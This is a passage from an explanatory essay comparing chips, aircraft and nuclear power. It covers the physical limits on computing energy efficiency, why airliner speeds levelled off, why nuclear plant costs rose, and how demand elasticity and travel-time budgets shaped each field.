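The figure for 2026 comes from *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a range of 1,000 to a million times the limit. So even after the fivefold shrink the IBM group had just demonstrated, each switch still used millions of times as much energy as the theoretical minimum.

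Computers as a whole have improved even more than single transistors. According to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the energy for one useful operation fell by a factor of more than a trillion, from about 100 joules in the 1940s to picojoules (trillionths of a joule) in modern chips. By comparison, Stine's speed curve, from a walker to a satellite in orbit, covers a factor of about 4,400.

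### How much room is left

Landauer's limit is a poor guide to how far ordinary chips can still improve, because a bit held with so little energy would often flip at random. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated a practical limit for chips of the present kind. They started with the energy of one switch, allowing 10 to 100 times Landauer's limit or more for reliability, and assumed that the simplest useful arithmetic operation, on four-bit numbers, needs between 30 and 3,000 switches. Then they added the energy for charging the wires, which is

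capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage².

Wires matter because they improve so little as they shrink. Ho and colleagues found that industry reports from 2007 to 2022 all gave the same capacitance per centimetre of wire. Nobody knows the best achievable value for most of the quantities in their calculation, so they repeated it many times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Their central estimate was that chips could become about 207 times as efficient as the H100, an AI chip that Nvidia began selling in 2022. One standard deviation either way gives a range of about 40 to 1,000 times.

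The energy efficiency of the leading AI chips has improved by about 40 per cent a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At that rate, a 207-fold gain would take about 16 years. Ho and colleagues cite a slower trend, a doubling every 2.7 years, at which it would take about 21. If new chips have kept to the faster trend since 2022, they have already improved nearly fourfold, leaving room for a further gain of about 50-fold. That is more than five doublings, though far less than the room that remained in 1970.

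The estimate assumes that engineers keep using electric charge, digital logic, and memory separate from the processor. It doesn't cover circuits that recover their energy instead of turning it into heat, or circuits that compute with light. The efficiency of the human brain suggests that other designs could use less energy. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) estimates that the brain uses about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation, roughly 7,000 times Landauer's limit. But estimates of how many operations a brain performs vary enormously, and a brain's operations are not equivalent to a chip's.

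Some parts of a computer have already stopped using less energy as transistors shrink. The same work reports Google's measurements of two generations of chips, named 45 and 7 nanometres. The energy for a 32-bit arithmetic operation fell about threefold, from 3.7 to 1.3 picojoules. The energy to fetch data from a separate memory chip stayed at 1,300 picojoules, about a thousand times that of the arithmetic on the newer chips, because shrinking transistors does not shorten the distance between two chips.

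### What speed costs an aircraft

A vehicle moving through air meets a drag force of

F = ½ × ρ × c × A × v²,

where ρ is the density of the air, c is the drag coefficient (a measure of how streamlined the vehicle is), A is its frontal area, and v is its speed. At twice the speed, the force is four times as great, so each kilometre takes four times the energy. The vehicle also covers each kilometre in half the time, so its engine must deliver eight times the power. A transistor that switches 1.4 times as fast because it is smaller uses about a third of the energy per switch. A vehicle that goes 1.4 times as fast uses about twice the energy per kilometre to overcome drag.

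This slightly exaggerates the penalty for an aeroplane. An aeroplane stays up by pushing air downwards, which takes less energy at higher speed because the wings meet more air each second. *Planes II*, a chapter by the physicist David MacKay, shows that the energy spent per kilometre on staying up falls with the square of the speed. At the most economical speed, it equals the energy spent on drag. Doubling that speed quadruples the energy spent on drag and cuts the energy spent on staying up to a quarter, so the total per kilometre is about 2.1 times as much.

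A good reply to this argument is that the aeroplane can fly higher, where thinner air causes less drag. The thrust needed at the most economical speed is a fraction of the aeroplane's weight, whatever the density of the air, but that speed doubles when the air is a quarter as dense. In MacKay's simplified model, an aeroplane that climbs high enough can therefore fly twice as fast on the same energy per kilometre.

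Airliners before 1950 show that this worked. In *What Price Speed*, Gabrielli and von Karman (1950) plotted the power, weight and top speed of 85 commercial aeroplanes. As top speeds rose from about 200 mph to 360 mph, the work needed to carry a given weight a given distance fell. They attributed much of this to high-altitude flight, along with better aerodynamics. Jet engines then let airliners fly higher and faster, and by the end of the 1960s they cruised at about 560 mph. Anyone who extrapolated airliner speeds at that time was extending a trend that had so far required little extra fuel.

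### Why flying higher stopped helping

For the Boeing 747 at a height of 10 km, MacKay's model gives a most economical speed of 540 mph, close to its real cruising speed. At roughly 13 km it gives about 660 mph, but that is the speed of sound at that height, and the model no longer applies at that speed. The speed of sound depends on the temperature of the air, not its density, and the temperature hardly changes between about 11 and 20 km, so flying higher does not raise the speed of sound.

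Near the speed of sound, air cannot move out of the aeroplane's way in time, and the pressure builds up into shock waves that carry energy away. This causes extra resistance called *wave drag*. Engineers usually measure its effect by the ratio of lift to drag, which is the number of tonnes of aeroplane that one tonne of thrust can keep in level flight. MacKay gives ratios of 17 to 19 for ordinary airliners. The ratio for Concorde, the Anglo-French airliner that flew at twice the speed of sound, was about 7, so its engines had to push about two and a half times as hard for each tonne of aeroplane.

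Better engines made up for part of this. Concorde's turned about 40 per cent of the fuel's energy into useful work at cruising speed, compared with the third that MacKay assumes for ordinary jets. It still needed about twice as much fuel energy per tonne-kilometre. It also weighed about 185 tonnes at take-off for some 100 passengers, while a 747 weighed about 360 tonnes for 400. Together, these figures mean that Concorde burned about four times as much fuel per passenger. (Whether enough people would pay for this was a question of demand.)

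Heat was the next obstacle. Air that a fast aeroplane brings to a stop against its nose warms to

T × (1 + 0.2 × M²),

where T is the temperature of the surrounding air above absolute zero and M is the speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. At 11 km, where the air is at about −56 °C, this gives about −25 °C for an ordinary airliner, 117 °C at twice the speed of sound, and over 330 °C at three times. Long exposure to temperatures much above 120 °C weakens ordinary aluminium alloys, so a faster airliner than Concorde would have needed titanium or steel. Climbing does little to help, because the formula contains no term for the density of the air.

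The shock waves also reach the ground as a sonic boom. Flying higher weakens the boom but spreads it over a wider strip of land. Because of the noise, the United States banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land in 1973, which ruled out most of the routes on which a supersonic airliner could have saved time. In 2025 the president ordered regulators to repeal the ban.

A bit is just as useful in a transistor a thousand times smaller, whereas an airliner has to carry people who weigh as much as they did in 1960, and the thrust it needs is proportional to its weight. In his talk, Feynman calculated that an engineer could shrink a car by a factor of about 4,000, to a millimetre across, and still make its parts accurately enough, but nobody could ride in a car that small.

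Ordinary airliners also have little room left for saving energy. MacKay estimates that a smoother flow of air over the wings would cut the energy per kilometre by about 7.5 per cent, and that blending the wings into the body would save about 9 per cent. A perfectly efficient engine, which nobody can build, would use a third of the fuel. All three together would make an airliner about 3.6 times as efficient, compared with the 207 times that Ho and colleagues estimated for chips. Aircraft did become more economical after speeds levelled off, as did ships and land vehicles, but only by a few times at most over half a century. Ingenia's *What Price Speed* (2005) redrew the 1950 chart with data up to 2004, and all three groups had moved below the old line of best performance.

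### What the physics explains

Chips had a great deal of physical headroom and aircraft had little, but the limits on flying through air do not apply to all transport. In a vacuum, a moving object needs no energy to keep moving, so no equivalent of Landauer's limit applies to each kilometre travelled. Accelerating a kilogram to orbital speed takes about 30 megajoules, less than the 40 in a kilogram of jet fuel. Stine was therefore right to think that physics allowed much faster travel than airliners offered.

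The way engineers could reach the headroom distinguishes chips from aircraft more clearly than the headroom itself. Each time engineers shrank a transistor by a factor of 1.4, they got a better product that they could sell at once, and the profit helped pay for the next step. Supersonic flight offered no such series of small, profitable steps. An airliner slightly faster than a 747 would have met shock waves without saving much time, and a much faster one would have needed a new shape, new materials and a lot more fuel. Space travel required rockets, which have to carry their own oxygen and throw away or recover most of their weight.

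Vehicles, if anything, gain from becoming larger. Gabrielli and von Karman explained that a ship's weight grows faster than the hull area rubbing against the water, so big ships need less power per tonne. Near their top speed, merchant ships needed about 6 per cent more power to go 1 per cent faster, because of the waves they made, and the only effective remedy was a longer ship. A longer ship needs a stronger hull, more capital and a bigger dock, whereas chip engineers could improve a product while using less silicon.

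If this explanation is right, the parts of a computer that benefit from smaller transistors should improve quickly, while the other parts lag behind. As expected, Google measured a drop in the energy used for arithmetic but no change in the energy used to fetch data from memory. Similarly, as the electronics in mobile phones became cheaper, the battery, case and keypad made up a growing share of the price.

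Dennard's rule does not explain the pace of shrinking, since engineers could have taken ten years over each step of 1.4 instead of two or three. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) similarly calls Dennard scaling necessary for Moore's law, because without it the added transistors would eventually have melted the chip, but not sufficient. "Necessary" goes too far, at least for the number of transistors. Transistor counts in processors kept doubling every two years for about ten years after the voltage stopped falling, because engineers stopped raising the speed at which chips ran. But "not sufficient" is right, since somebody had to pay for the research and find buyers for the chips.

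A large physical advantage is also not enough to make a technology cheap. Completely splitting a kilogram of uranium-235 releases roughly three million times as much energy as burning a kilogram of coal, yet in several countries nuclear reactors became more expensive as engineers built more of them.

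## Why did nuclear power grow dearer despite its physical promise?

Uranium's great physical advantage is in its fuel, and fuel is a small part of the cost of nuclear electricity. Gielecki and Hewlett, in *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, a 1994 review for the US Energy Information Administration, put the cost of building a plant at 60 to 70 per cent of the cost of each kilowatt-hour. Their figures for 1992 give the running costs:

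| Cents per kilowatt-hour, 1992 | Nuclear | Fossil fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | 0.61 | 1.75 |
| Operation and maintenance | 1.64 | 0.53 |
| Total | 2.25 | 2.28 |

Nuclear fuel held millions of times as much energy per kilogram but still cost about a third as much per unit of electricity, and plants spent almost all of that saving on operation and maintenance. By one private count that Gielecki and Hewlett cite, the average American nuclear plant had 150 employees in 1977 and more than 1,000 in 1990. Steel, concrete and labour made up most of the cost of nuclear power, and they had far less room for improvement than the fuel did.

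### Forecasts for the year 2000

The most famous promise dates from 1954, when Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". His defenders say he meant fusion, on which the AEC was then working in secret. *Too Cheap to Meter*, by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian Thomas Wellock, finds no evidence for this in Strauss's papers. A few days after the speech, reporters asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles" (fission reactors), and he repeated the prediction. But he had told the writers that he was speaking for himself, and the power industry disowned the phrase. One utility's president called it a myth, because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill.

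The AEC's forecasts were cautious at first. In 1962 it expected 40 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1980, when the country had about 52. Then orders boomed. Resources magazine reported that utilities planned 30 new plants in the first nine and a half months of 1967, and that the AEC kept raising its long-range projection. By 1972 the AEC was forecasting 825 to 1,500 gigawatts for 2000. Capacity was 99 gigawatts in 1994 and about the same in 2000, so the forecast was 8 to 15 times too high. Capacity was roughly 15 gigawatts in 1972 and would have had to double every four to five years for 28 years to meet the forecast, about the pace of the European forecast of 1967.

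Later forecasts were lower but still too high. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the government still expected 340 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000 just before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. GAO also calculated that if regulators issued no more construction permits, finishing the plants that already had them would bring capacity to 152 gigawatts. The country ended up with about two-thirds of the 152 gigawatts because utilities cancelled many plants.

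Weak demand explains much of the gap. American electricity demand grew by 8.3 per cent a year from 1950 to 1973 and by 2.9 per cent a year over the next two decades. From 1973 to 2000, the faster rate would have multiplied demand by about 8.6 and the slower one by about 2.2. Extending the old trend would therefore have overestimated demand by a factor of four, which leaves a factor of two to four to explain. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences likewise found that a set of models from the early 1970s all greatly overestimated American energy use in 2000. Slower demand mainly explains why utilities built fewer plants, but it does not explain why each plant cost so much more.

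### What the plants cost

Economists usually compare plants by *overnight cost*, which is what a plant would cost if the builders could finish it in one night and pay no interest. Gielecki and Hewlett reported overnight costs for 75 American plants, in 1982 dollars per kilowatt:

| Construction began | Plants | Estimate at the start | Final cost | Final ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | 298 | 623 | 2.1 |
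| 1968–69 | 26 | 361 | 1,062 | 2.9 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | 404 | 1,407 | 3.5 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | 594 | 1,891 | 3.2 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | 615 | 2,346 | 3.8 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | 794 | 2,132 | 2.7 |

Utilities kept raising their cost estimates, but the estimates were still too low. The starting estimate for plants begun in 1976–77 was lower than the final cost of plants begun eight years earlier. Even when a plant was 90 per cent complete, its final cost exceeded the latest estimate by about 14 per cent on average.

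Planners generally assume that nuclear power follows an experience curve, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage, estimated at 1 to 10 per cent, each time the total capacity built doubles. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, found that cost more than doubled with each doubling of capacity across 107 American plants. An average across designs could hide progress within each design, so they examined the four standard designs with more than 8 gigawatts installed separately. Costs rose in all four. The first plant built was the cheapest in three of the designs and among the cheapest in the fourth.

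Indirect costs, such as engineering offices, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 per cent of the increase in the cost of one Westinghouse design between 1976 and 1987. Work on site had also slowed down. A survey at the time found that craft workers were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, mostly because they lacked materials or tools, or because crews got in each other's way.

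### Was it regulation?

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, cites the same 72 per cent as evidence that regulation raised costs, because complying with stricter rules takes more engineers and managers. The argument has considerable merit. American regulators changed their requirements while plants were under construction, forcing builders to redo finished work.

Two studies estimate that regulation caused a modest share of the extra cost. Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30 per cent of the rise between 1976 and 2017 in the cost of containment buildings, the airtight shells around reactors, to safety staff interfering with the work. They add that rules may also have caused part of the rest, so the true share may be higher. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) models the cost difference between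 a well-run and a typical American plant of 1987. It assigns 41 per cent of the extra cost to design and management, 26 per cent to construction subcontractors, 22 per cent to the regulator and 11 per cent to equipment suppliers. These shares depend heavily on assumptions. Lowering the assumed skill of the subcontractors from medium-high to medium raised their share from 26 to 38 per cent.

France is a better test because its rules were stable, one state utility ordered the reactors in batches, and the designs were standardised. Grubler (2009), in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, called the French programme arguably the most successful nuclear expansion in any industrialised country, but found that the inflation-adjusted cost per kilowatt more than tripled between the first and last generations of its 58 reactors. Average construction time rose from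 63 months for the first series to 126 for the last, and American regulators cannot have caused either increase.

*Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* uses figures that France's national audit office published in 2012. It concludes that earlier studies overstated the rise in French costs, and that costs fell with experience among reactors of the same size and type. On this account, France would have saved money by repeating its old designs instead of moving to bigger reactors and new designs. The four American designs are evidence that repetition doesn't save much, although plants that shared a reactor model often differed in everything around it.

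### Is rising cost inherent?

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, argued that researchers had generalised from two countries and two decades. They collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all those ever built, and found that trends varied greatly by country and period. They concluded that nuclear technology does not inherently become more expensive. *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, from the Breakthrough Institute, the pro-nuclear research group where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, adds that there is hardly any other field in which people get worse at a task the more they do it.

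Koomey, Hultman and Grubler sharply criticised the study in *A Reply to "Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors"*. They wrote that South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs fell in the modern era, and that its national utility supplied the figures without an independent audit. They also objected to the French data, because the auditors had left out €10 billion of engineering and other costs. Including that sum and the full interest raises the cost of the French programme from €73 billion to €106 billion. Grubler was defending his own earlier result, but the objection about interest is sound.

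Interest matters because a nuclear plant earns nothing until it is finished. If the builder pays equal sums at the end of each year for T years and borrows at a rate r, the bill on completion is the overnight cost multiplied by

((1 + r)^T − 1) / (r × T).

At 10 per cent interest, with spending spread evenly over construction, a plant costs 1.22 times its interest-free cost if it takes five years to build and 1.59 times if it takes ten. High interest rates therefore made delays much more expensive in the 1970s and 1980s. They cannot explain the rise in the table of American plants, because those figures exclude interest.

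Lovering and colleagues are probably right that nuclear costs need not always rise, but the comparison with chips changes little either way. Even in the favourable cases, costs held steady or fell slowly, and no country has had a long run of rapid reductions.

### Why large machines are hard to divide into modules

The MIT engineer Daniel Whitney gives a reason that would apply in any country. When the Pentagon's research agency urged him and his colleagues to design machines the way engineers design chips, he replied in *Physical Limits to Modularity* (2002) that this is impossible for machines that carry a lot of power. A chip needs power only to represent information, whereas an engine or a ship's propeller exists to deliver power.

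All devices have side effects. In a chip they are weak, and designers can suppress them by moving wires further apart or correcting errors afterwards. Small voltage disturbances do no harm, because a circuit that runs at 5 volts treats anything above 4.5 as a one and anything below 0.5 as a zero. In a powerful machine, the most dangerous side effects, such as vibration and cracking, involve about as much power as the main function. Engineers must balance a jet engine's rotor to within about a hundredth of a per cent, or it will fly apart.

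Reactors fit Whitney's argument well, although he does not discuss them. A large reactor produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, and just after shutdown its fuel still gives off 6 or 7 per cent of that, about 200 megawatts. Operators cannot switch this heat off, so the plant needs pumps and backup power to keep the fuel cool, and a containment building in case the cooling fails.

Parts of a powerful machine also affect each other more than logic gates do. A logic gate draws almost no power from the gate before it, so it works the same way in a system as on its own. An engine behaves differently when it drives a load. Whitney estimates that a turbine as unaffected by its propeller as one gate is by the next would be the size of a house, with a propeller the size of a small fan. Chip designers can therefore test a few kinds of element once and then combine millions of copies, while machine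 designers have to design most parts for one particular product and check them again after assembly.

Whitney compared the effort this takes (the last column is worked out from his figures):

| | Parts | People | Years | Parts per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microprocessor | 3 million | 300 | 3 | about 3,300 |
| Car | 10,000 | 750–1,500 | about 4 | about 2 to 3 |
| Airliner | 3 million | 5,000 | 5 | 120 |

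The comparison overstates the chip's advantage, because the chip's parts are copies of a few types and the count leaves out the people who developed the manufacturing process. The count also leaves out thousands of engineers at the airliner's subcontractors. Whitney himself warns against concluding that chip designers are better engineers, because much of a machine designer's work is anticipating side effects.

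Machine designers also save weight and money by giving one part several jobs. Separating those jobs can raise costs, as the containment building shows. In older Westinghouse plants, a steel liner and a concrete wall worked together to resist pressure from inside and impacts from outside. For its newer AP1000 reactor, Westinghouse separated the two so that air could flow between them and cool the reactor without pumps. Each layer then had to stand on its own, and the steel became five times thicker. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that the thicker steel accounted for 70 per cent of the rise in the building's direct cost between 1987 and 2017. They estimate that automated construction could cut the cost by about a third, which would still leave it 30 per cent above the 1976 level.

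Chips became less modular when they began to use more power. In lecture slides from 2006, Whitney pointed out that processors had become so hot that chip designers, computer makers and software writers had to work on the problem together.

### Few chances to learn

A large solar farm can deliver as much peak power as a reactor, so total power cannot fully explain why nuclear power grew more expensive. The farm uses millions of panels of a few hundred watts each, and the factory can improve the next batch. Koomey and colleagues distinguish between the savings from building bigger units, which nuclear engineers pursued, and the savings from making many identical units, which solar and wind manufacturers pursued. They judge the second effect far more powerful at present.

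In the American sample, larger reactors cost more per kilowatt, not less as expected, because they took so much longer to build that the extra costs outweighed the savings from size. Large units also gave engineers fewer chances to learn. France built six series of reactors in about thirty years, and an engineer who had to wait ten years to see each finished plant would have seen only three. A chip takes roughly three months to pass through a factory, so one team could test 120 successive versions in thirty years, and the many teams across the industry could test thousands.

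If each of those 120 versions is 1 per cent better than the last, the final one is 3.3 times as good as the first. To match that with three versions, the second and third plants would each have to be about 80 per cent better than the one before. American utilities ordered about 200 reactors between 1965 and 1973, before anyone had learned much from running large ones.

Forsyth and colleagues report that new nuclear plants in the United States, France, Finland and Britain have often cost more than twice the original estimate. The two AP1000 reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, which opened in 2023 and 2024, cost more than $30 billion, compared with an initial estimate of $14 billion. The reactors include large prefabricated modules, but workers at Vogtle and at a similar site in South Carolina placed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed.

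Small reactors are meant to move more of the work into factories and repeat it more often. In May 2025 Ontario's government approved the first of four 300-megawatt reactors at Darlington and put the cost of all four at C$20.9 billion, or about C$17,400 per kilowatt, close to what Vogtle cost. The first reactor accounts for C$6.1 billion and shared facilities for C$1.6 billion, so the other three would average C$4.4 billion, 28 per cent less than the first. Planners assume that costs fall by at most 10 per cent each time the number of reactors doubles. At that rate, building 64 reactors would cut the cost by only another third. Each of these small reactors produces nearly 900 megawatts of heat, about ninety times the power that Whitney gives for an airliner.

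## Why did demand for computing keep growing while demand for speed levelled off?

American utilities cancelled many reactors partly because demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. Chipmakers had bad years too, but over the decades demand for computing was elastic, so falling prices raised total spending and funded the next generation of chips. In the 1960s, aircraft makers expected passengers to pay for speed in much the same way.

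### When a price cut raises revenue

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought for a one per cent fall in price. If the elasticity, ε, is the same at every price P, the quantity bought is proportional to P^(−ε). Revenue is price times quantity, so it is proportional to

P × P^(−ε) = P^(1−ε).

When ε is above 1, the exponent is negative and revenue rises as the price falls, but when ε is below 1, revenue falls with the price.

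A price fall of 30 per cent a year is realistic for computing. Bergal (2020) reports that the price of a gigabyte of memory fell by around 33 per cent a year over the long run, though by only 12 to 15 per cent a year after 2010. With a fall of 30 per cent a year, a small difference in elasticity decides whether the industry grows or shrinks:

| Elasticity | Quantity bought, yearly change | Revenue, yearly change | Revenue after ten years |
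|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +20% | −16% | about a sixth |
| 1 | +43% | none | unchanged |
| 1.5 | +71% | +20% | about six times |

Firms that spend a fixed share of revenue on research would therefore see their research budget grow sixfold over ten years in one case and shrink to a sixth in the other. In the second case, the more the engineers improve the product, the less money they have for further improvements.

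The price elasticity of demand need not be very high to keep the research going. Research on chips rose about 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 7 per cent a year. If prices fell by 30 per cent a year, an elasticity of 1.2 would have made revenue grow at about the same rate, so a constant share of revenue would have paid for the research.

Revenue can also grow when elasticity is below 1 if something other than price raises demand, such as higher incomes or a new use. With an elasticity of 0.5 and prices falling by 30 per cent a year, demand at a given price would have to grow by about 20 per cent a year to keep revenue level.

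### How strongly did buyers respond?

The elasticity of demand for computers is hard to measure because by the time a machine's price falls, better ones are on sale. *Estimating Demand Elasticities in a Differentiated Product Industry*, which covers personal computers, deals with this by using each machine's features to measure how far apart competing machines are in quality. The industry's revenue depends on the elasticity for computers as a whole, which is usually much lower than the elasticity for one model because a customer who rejects one model can buy a similar one.

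The economist Erik Brynjolfsson provides a rough way to estimate it. Brynjolfsson (1994), in *Some Estimates of the Contribution of Information Technology to Consumer Welfare*, calculated that American spending on information technology in 1987 brought buyers a net gain of $50 billion to $70 billion, and that the value to them was about three times what they paid the producers. On a demand curve with constant elasticity above 1, the buyers' net gain equals

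spending ÷ (ε − 1).

A net gain of three times spending implies an elasticity of about 1.3. If the threefold figure includes the price buyers paid, the net gain is twice spending and the elasticity is 1.5. Both results are approximate because they assume that the demand curve keeps its shape at prices far above any that buyers faced in 1987.

Buyers respond much less to price over a single year. *Are the Major DRAM Suppliers Stunting DRAM Demand?*, an article in the trade magazine I-Connect007, reports that memory cost 47 per cent more in January 2018 than a year earlier. The number of bits sold grew by 40 per cent in 2016, but its yearly growth averaged only 13 per cent between May 2017 and January 2018. If sales would otherwise have kept growing at 40 per cent, the price rise cut them by about a fifth, which gives an elasticity of roughly 0.6. Unusually strong demand may have helped push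 the price up, in which case this figure is too low. But a phone maker with a finished design cannot quickly change how much memory it needs, so a weak response within a year is plausible.

*DRAM Pricing*, by the chip company Tezzaron, covers the same market over a longer period and reports that the number of bits sold grows every year. Revenue is erratic, however, because the price is so volatile. Falling prices therefore brought memory makers higher revenue over decades, but not reliably from one year to the next.

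### Two centuries of cheaper computing

The economist William Nordhaus found in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* that performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since manual computing, depending on the measure. Nearly all of this improvement came after a break in the trend around the Second World War. In an earlier version, *The Progress of Computing* (2001), he estimated that performance had improved perhaps tenfold in the century before the war, and that computer power grew by 55 per cent a year from 1940 to 2001, doubling about every 19 months.

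The cost of computation has kept falling, but more slowly. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) took account of new types of chip and cloud computing, and found that the cost was still falling rapidly. They date the slowdown only to the mid-2010s.

People's use of computing grew about as fast as its cost fell. Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World’s Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, estimated the world's total capacity up to 2007. The last column applies their yearly rates to the 21 years from 1986:

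| Capacity | Yearly growth | Growth over 21 years |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computing | 58% | about 15,000 times |
| Two-way telecommunication | 28% | about 180 times |
| Stored information | 23% | about 80 times |
| Broadcasting | 6% | about 3 times |

By 2007 the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second, or nearly a billion per person. Broadcasting grew slowest, and it is useful only while somebody is watching or listening.

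These growth rates provide a second, cruder estimate of elasticity. If capacity grew by 58 per cent a year while a dollar bought 55 per cent more computing each year, spending rose by only about 2 per cent a year and the elasticity was barely above 1. But in conventional quality-adjusted price indexes, computer prices fell by closer to 20 per cent a year. At that rate, spending rose by 26 per cent a year and the elasticity was about 2. Nordhaus points out that price declines based on performance are much larger than the official ones, so the estimate depends on how one measures the price of computing. Some of the growth in use also came from higher incomes, better software and the internet. The elasticity was probably above 1, but perhaps not by much.

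### What a faster flight saves

Flying twice as fast halves the time in the air, so each doubling saves half as much time as the last. Time spent getting to the airport, waiting and getting home does not shrink at all. For a flight of 5,600 km, about the distance from London to New York, with three hours on the ground:

| Speed | Time in the air | Saved by the last doubling | Door to door |
|---|---|---|---|
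| 800 km/h | 7 hours | | 10 hours |
| 1,600 km/h | 3.5 hours | 3.5 hours | 6.5 hours |
| 3,200 km/h | 1.75 hours | 1.75 hours | 4.75 hours |

Ground time matters even more on shorter flights. *Long-Term Trends in Global Passenger Mobility* (Schäfer, 2007) gives an average speed of 660 km/h between airports for American domestic flights, but only about 260 km/h from door to door. If ground time stayed the same, doubling the aeroplane's speed would raise the door-to-door speed to about 325 km/h, a gain of a quarter. Even an instantaneous flight would raise it only to about 430 km/h.

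Faster computers also save less and less time for someone waiting at a screen, since cutting a wait from ten seconds to five saves more time than cutting it from one second to half a second. But people can give a faster computer more work, and they don't have to be there while it runs. One person can also use a thousand processors at once, whereas a traveller can take only one flight at a time.

### Do people travel for a fixed time each day?

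In the 1970s the transport analyst Yacov Zahavi proposed that people on average spend a roughly constant amount of time travelling each day, whatever their income or means of transport. This limited travel-time budget seems to explain why demand for speed would level off.

There is a lot of country-level evidence for it. *The Past and Future of Global Mobility* (Schafer and Victor, 1997) found an average of 1.1 hours of travel a day, with similar figures for African villages, Japan and North America. Cesare Marchetti applied the idea to history. A person who walks at 5 km/h for an hour a day, out and back, can reach places 2.5 km from home. *Anthropological Invariants in Travel Behavior* (Marchetti, 1994) reported that the territories of Greek villages are about this size, and that no large ancient city had walls more than 5 km across. Berlin had a radius of 2.5 km in 1800 and about 20 km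 once people had cars. Marchetti attributed the hour to instinct, noting that even prisoners serving life sentences walk for an hour a day, but this is weak evidence because prisons decide how long inmates may walk.

*Energy use per hour is key determinant of future transport energy consumption* (Hunter-Batal, Fajzel and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent figures on travel time, combining surveys from 43 countries with 4.4 billion people. People travelled for an average of 1.27 hours a day, including travel for pay, such as driving a bus. This average showed no significant trend with income, whereas time spent on farming falls from about 1.5 hours a day in poor countries to a couple of minutes in the richest. But national averages for travel ranged from 0.8 hours in Morocco to 1.8 in South Korea, so Hunter-Batal and colleagues describe the result as a central tendency, not a constant.

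The case against a constant travel time is stronger for smaller groups. Mokhtarian and Chen (2004), in *TTB or not TTB, that is the question*, reviewed more than two dozen studies and concluded that travel time is not constant "except, perhaps, at the most aggregate level". It varies with income, sex, employment, car ownership and neighbourhood density. Many surveys left out walking, which took up 30 to 40 per cent of travel time in Britain in the 1970s. American surveys recorded a rise in travel time from 46 minutes a day in 1983 to 79 in 2001, but it is hard to tell how much of the rise was real, because better surveys also catch more short trips.

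Zahavi's method is also open to criticism. He averaged only over people who had made a trip, because that gave stable results and averaging over everyone did not. *A Review and Discussion of the Literature on Travel Time and Money* (Chen and Mokhtarian, 1999) calls this selective acceptance of results that fit a preconception. It also cites a study in which people with a commute ten minutes shorter spent about seven more minutes at home, two more on activities elsewhere, and only 0.36 more on other travel. If they had kept to a strict travel-time budget, they would have spent all ten minutes on other travel.

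Even if the travel-time budget is real, it does not explain why aircraft stopped getting faster. Schafer and Victor used it to argue that travel would speed up, because people who want to go further as they get richer, but won't spend more time travelling, have to go faster. Marchetti expected the same, and imagined a magnetic train in an airless tube that would let a woman in Casablanca work in Paris and be home to cook dinner. The train would accelerate at half the strength of gravity for half the journey and brake for the rest. The journey would take 20 minutes, which means a top speed of about 11,000 km/h.

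People travelled faster mostly by switching to vehicles that already existed. Schäfer estimates that the average North American covered 30 km a day in 1950 and 70 km in 2000, probably in about the same time. If travel took 1.2 hours a day in both years, average speed rose from 25 to 58 km/h, although aircraft had stopped getting faster by the end of the 1960s. In 2000 the average North American spent only about two minutes a day in aircraft and fast trains, or 12 hours a year. Aircraft twice as fast would have saved about six hours a year, so few people had much to gain from them.

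Zahavi also found that households spend a fairly stable share of their income on travel, 10 to 15 per cent for those with a motor vehicle. If the share is fixed, spending does not change when travel gets cheaper, so the price elasticity of demand is exactly 1. The transport industry's revenue then grows with incomes and not with its own improvements.

### Concorde and its successors

Concorde was the main commercial test of how much passengers would pay for speed. Britain and France agreed to build it in 1962 and expected development to cost £150 million to £170 million. It cost more than £1 billion, though inflation accounts for part of the increase. In the 1960s airlines took options on more than 70 Concordes, and American officials expected a market for about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. Pan Am and TWA dropped their options in January 1973, and later that year oil prices began a fourfold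 rise, a serious problem for an aircraft that used so much fuel. Only 14 Concordes entered service, all with the British and French state airlines.

Concorde crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours. In 1997 a return ticket between New York and London cost $7,995, more than 30 times the cheapest fare. A passenger who chose Concorde over the cheapest fare paid about $1,100 extra for each of the seven hours saved on the round trip. Passengers who would otherwise have flown first class paid a much smaller premium, and British Airways made an operating profit on Concorde for years, but taxpayers had paid for the plane's development. An Air France Concorde crashed near Paris in 2000, killing 113 people, and both airlines retired the aircraft in 2003. In 27 years British Airways' Concordes carried about 2.5 million passengers, fewer than the world's airlines carried on an average day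 in 2003.

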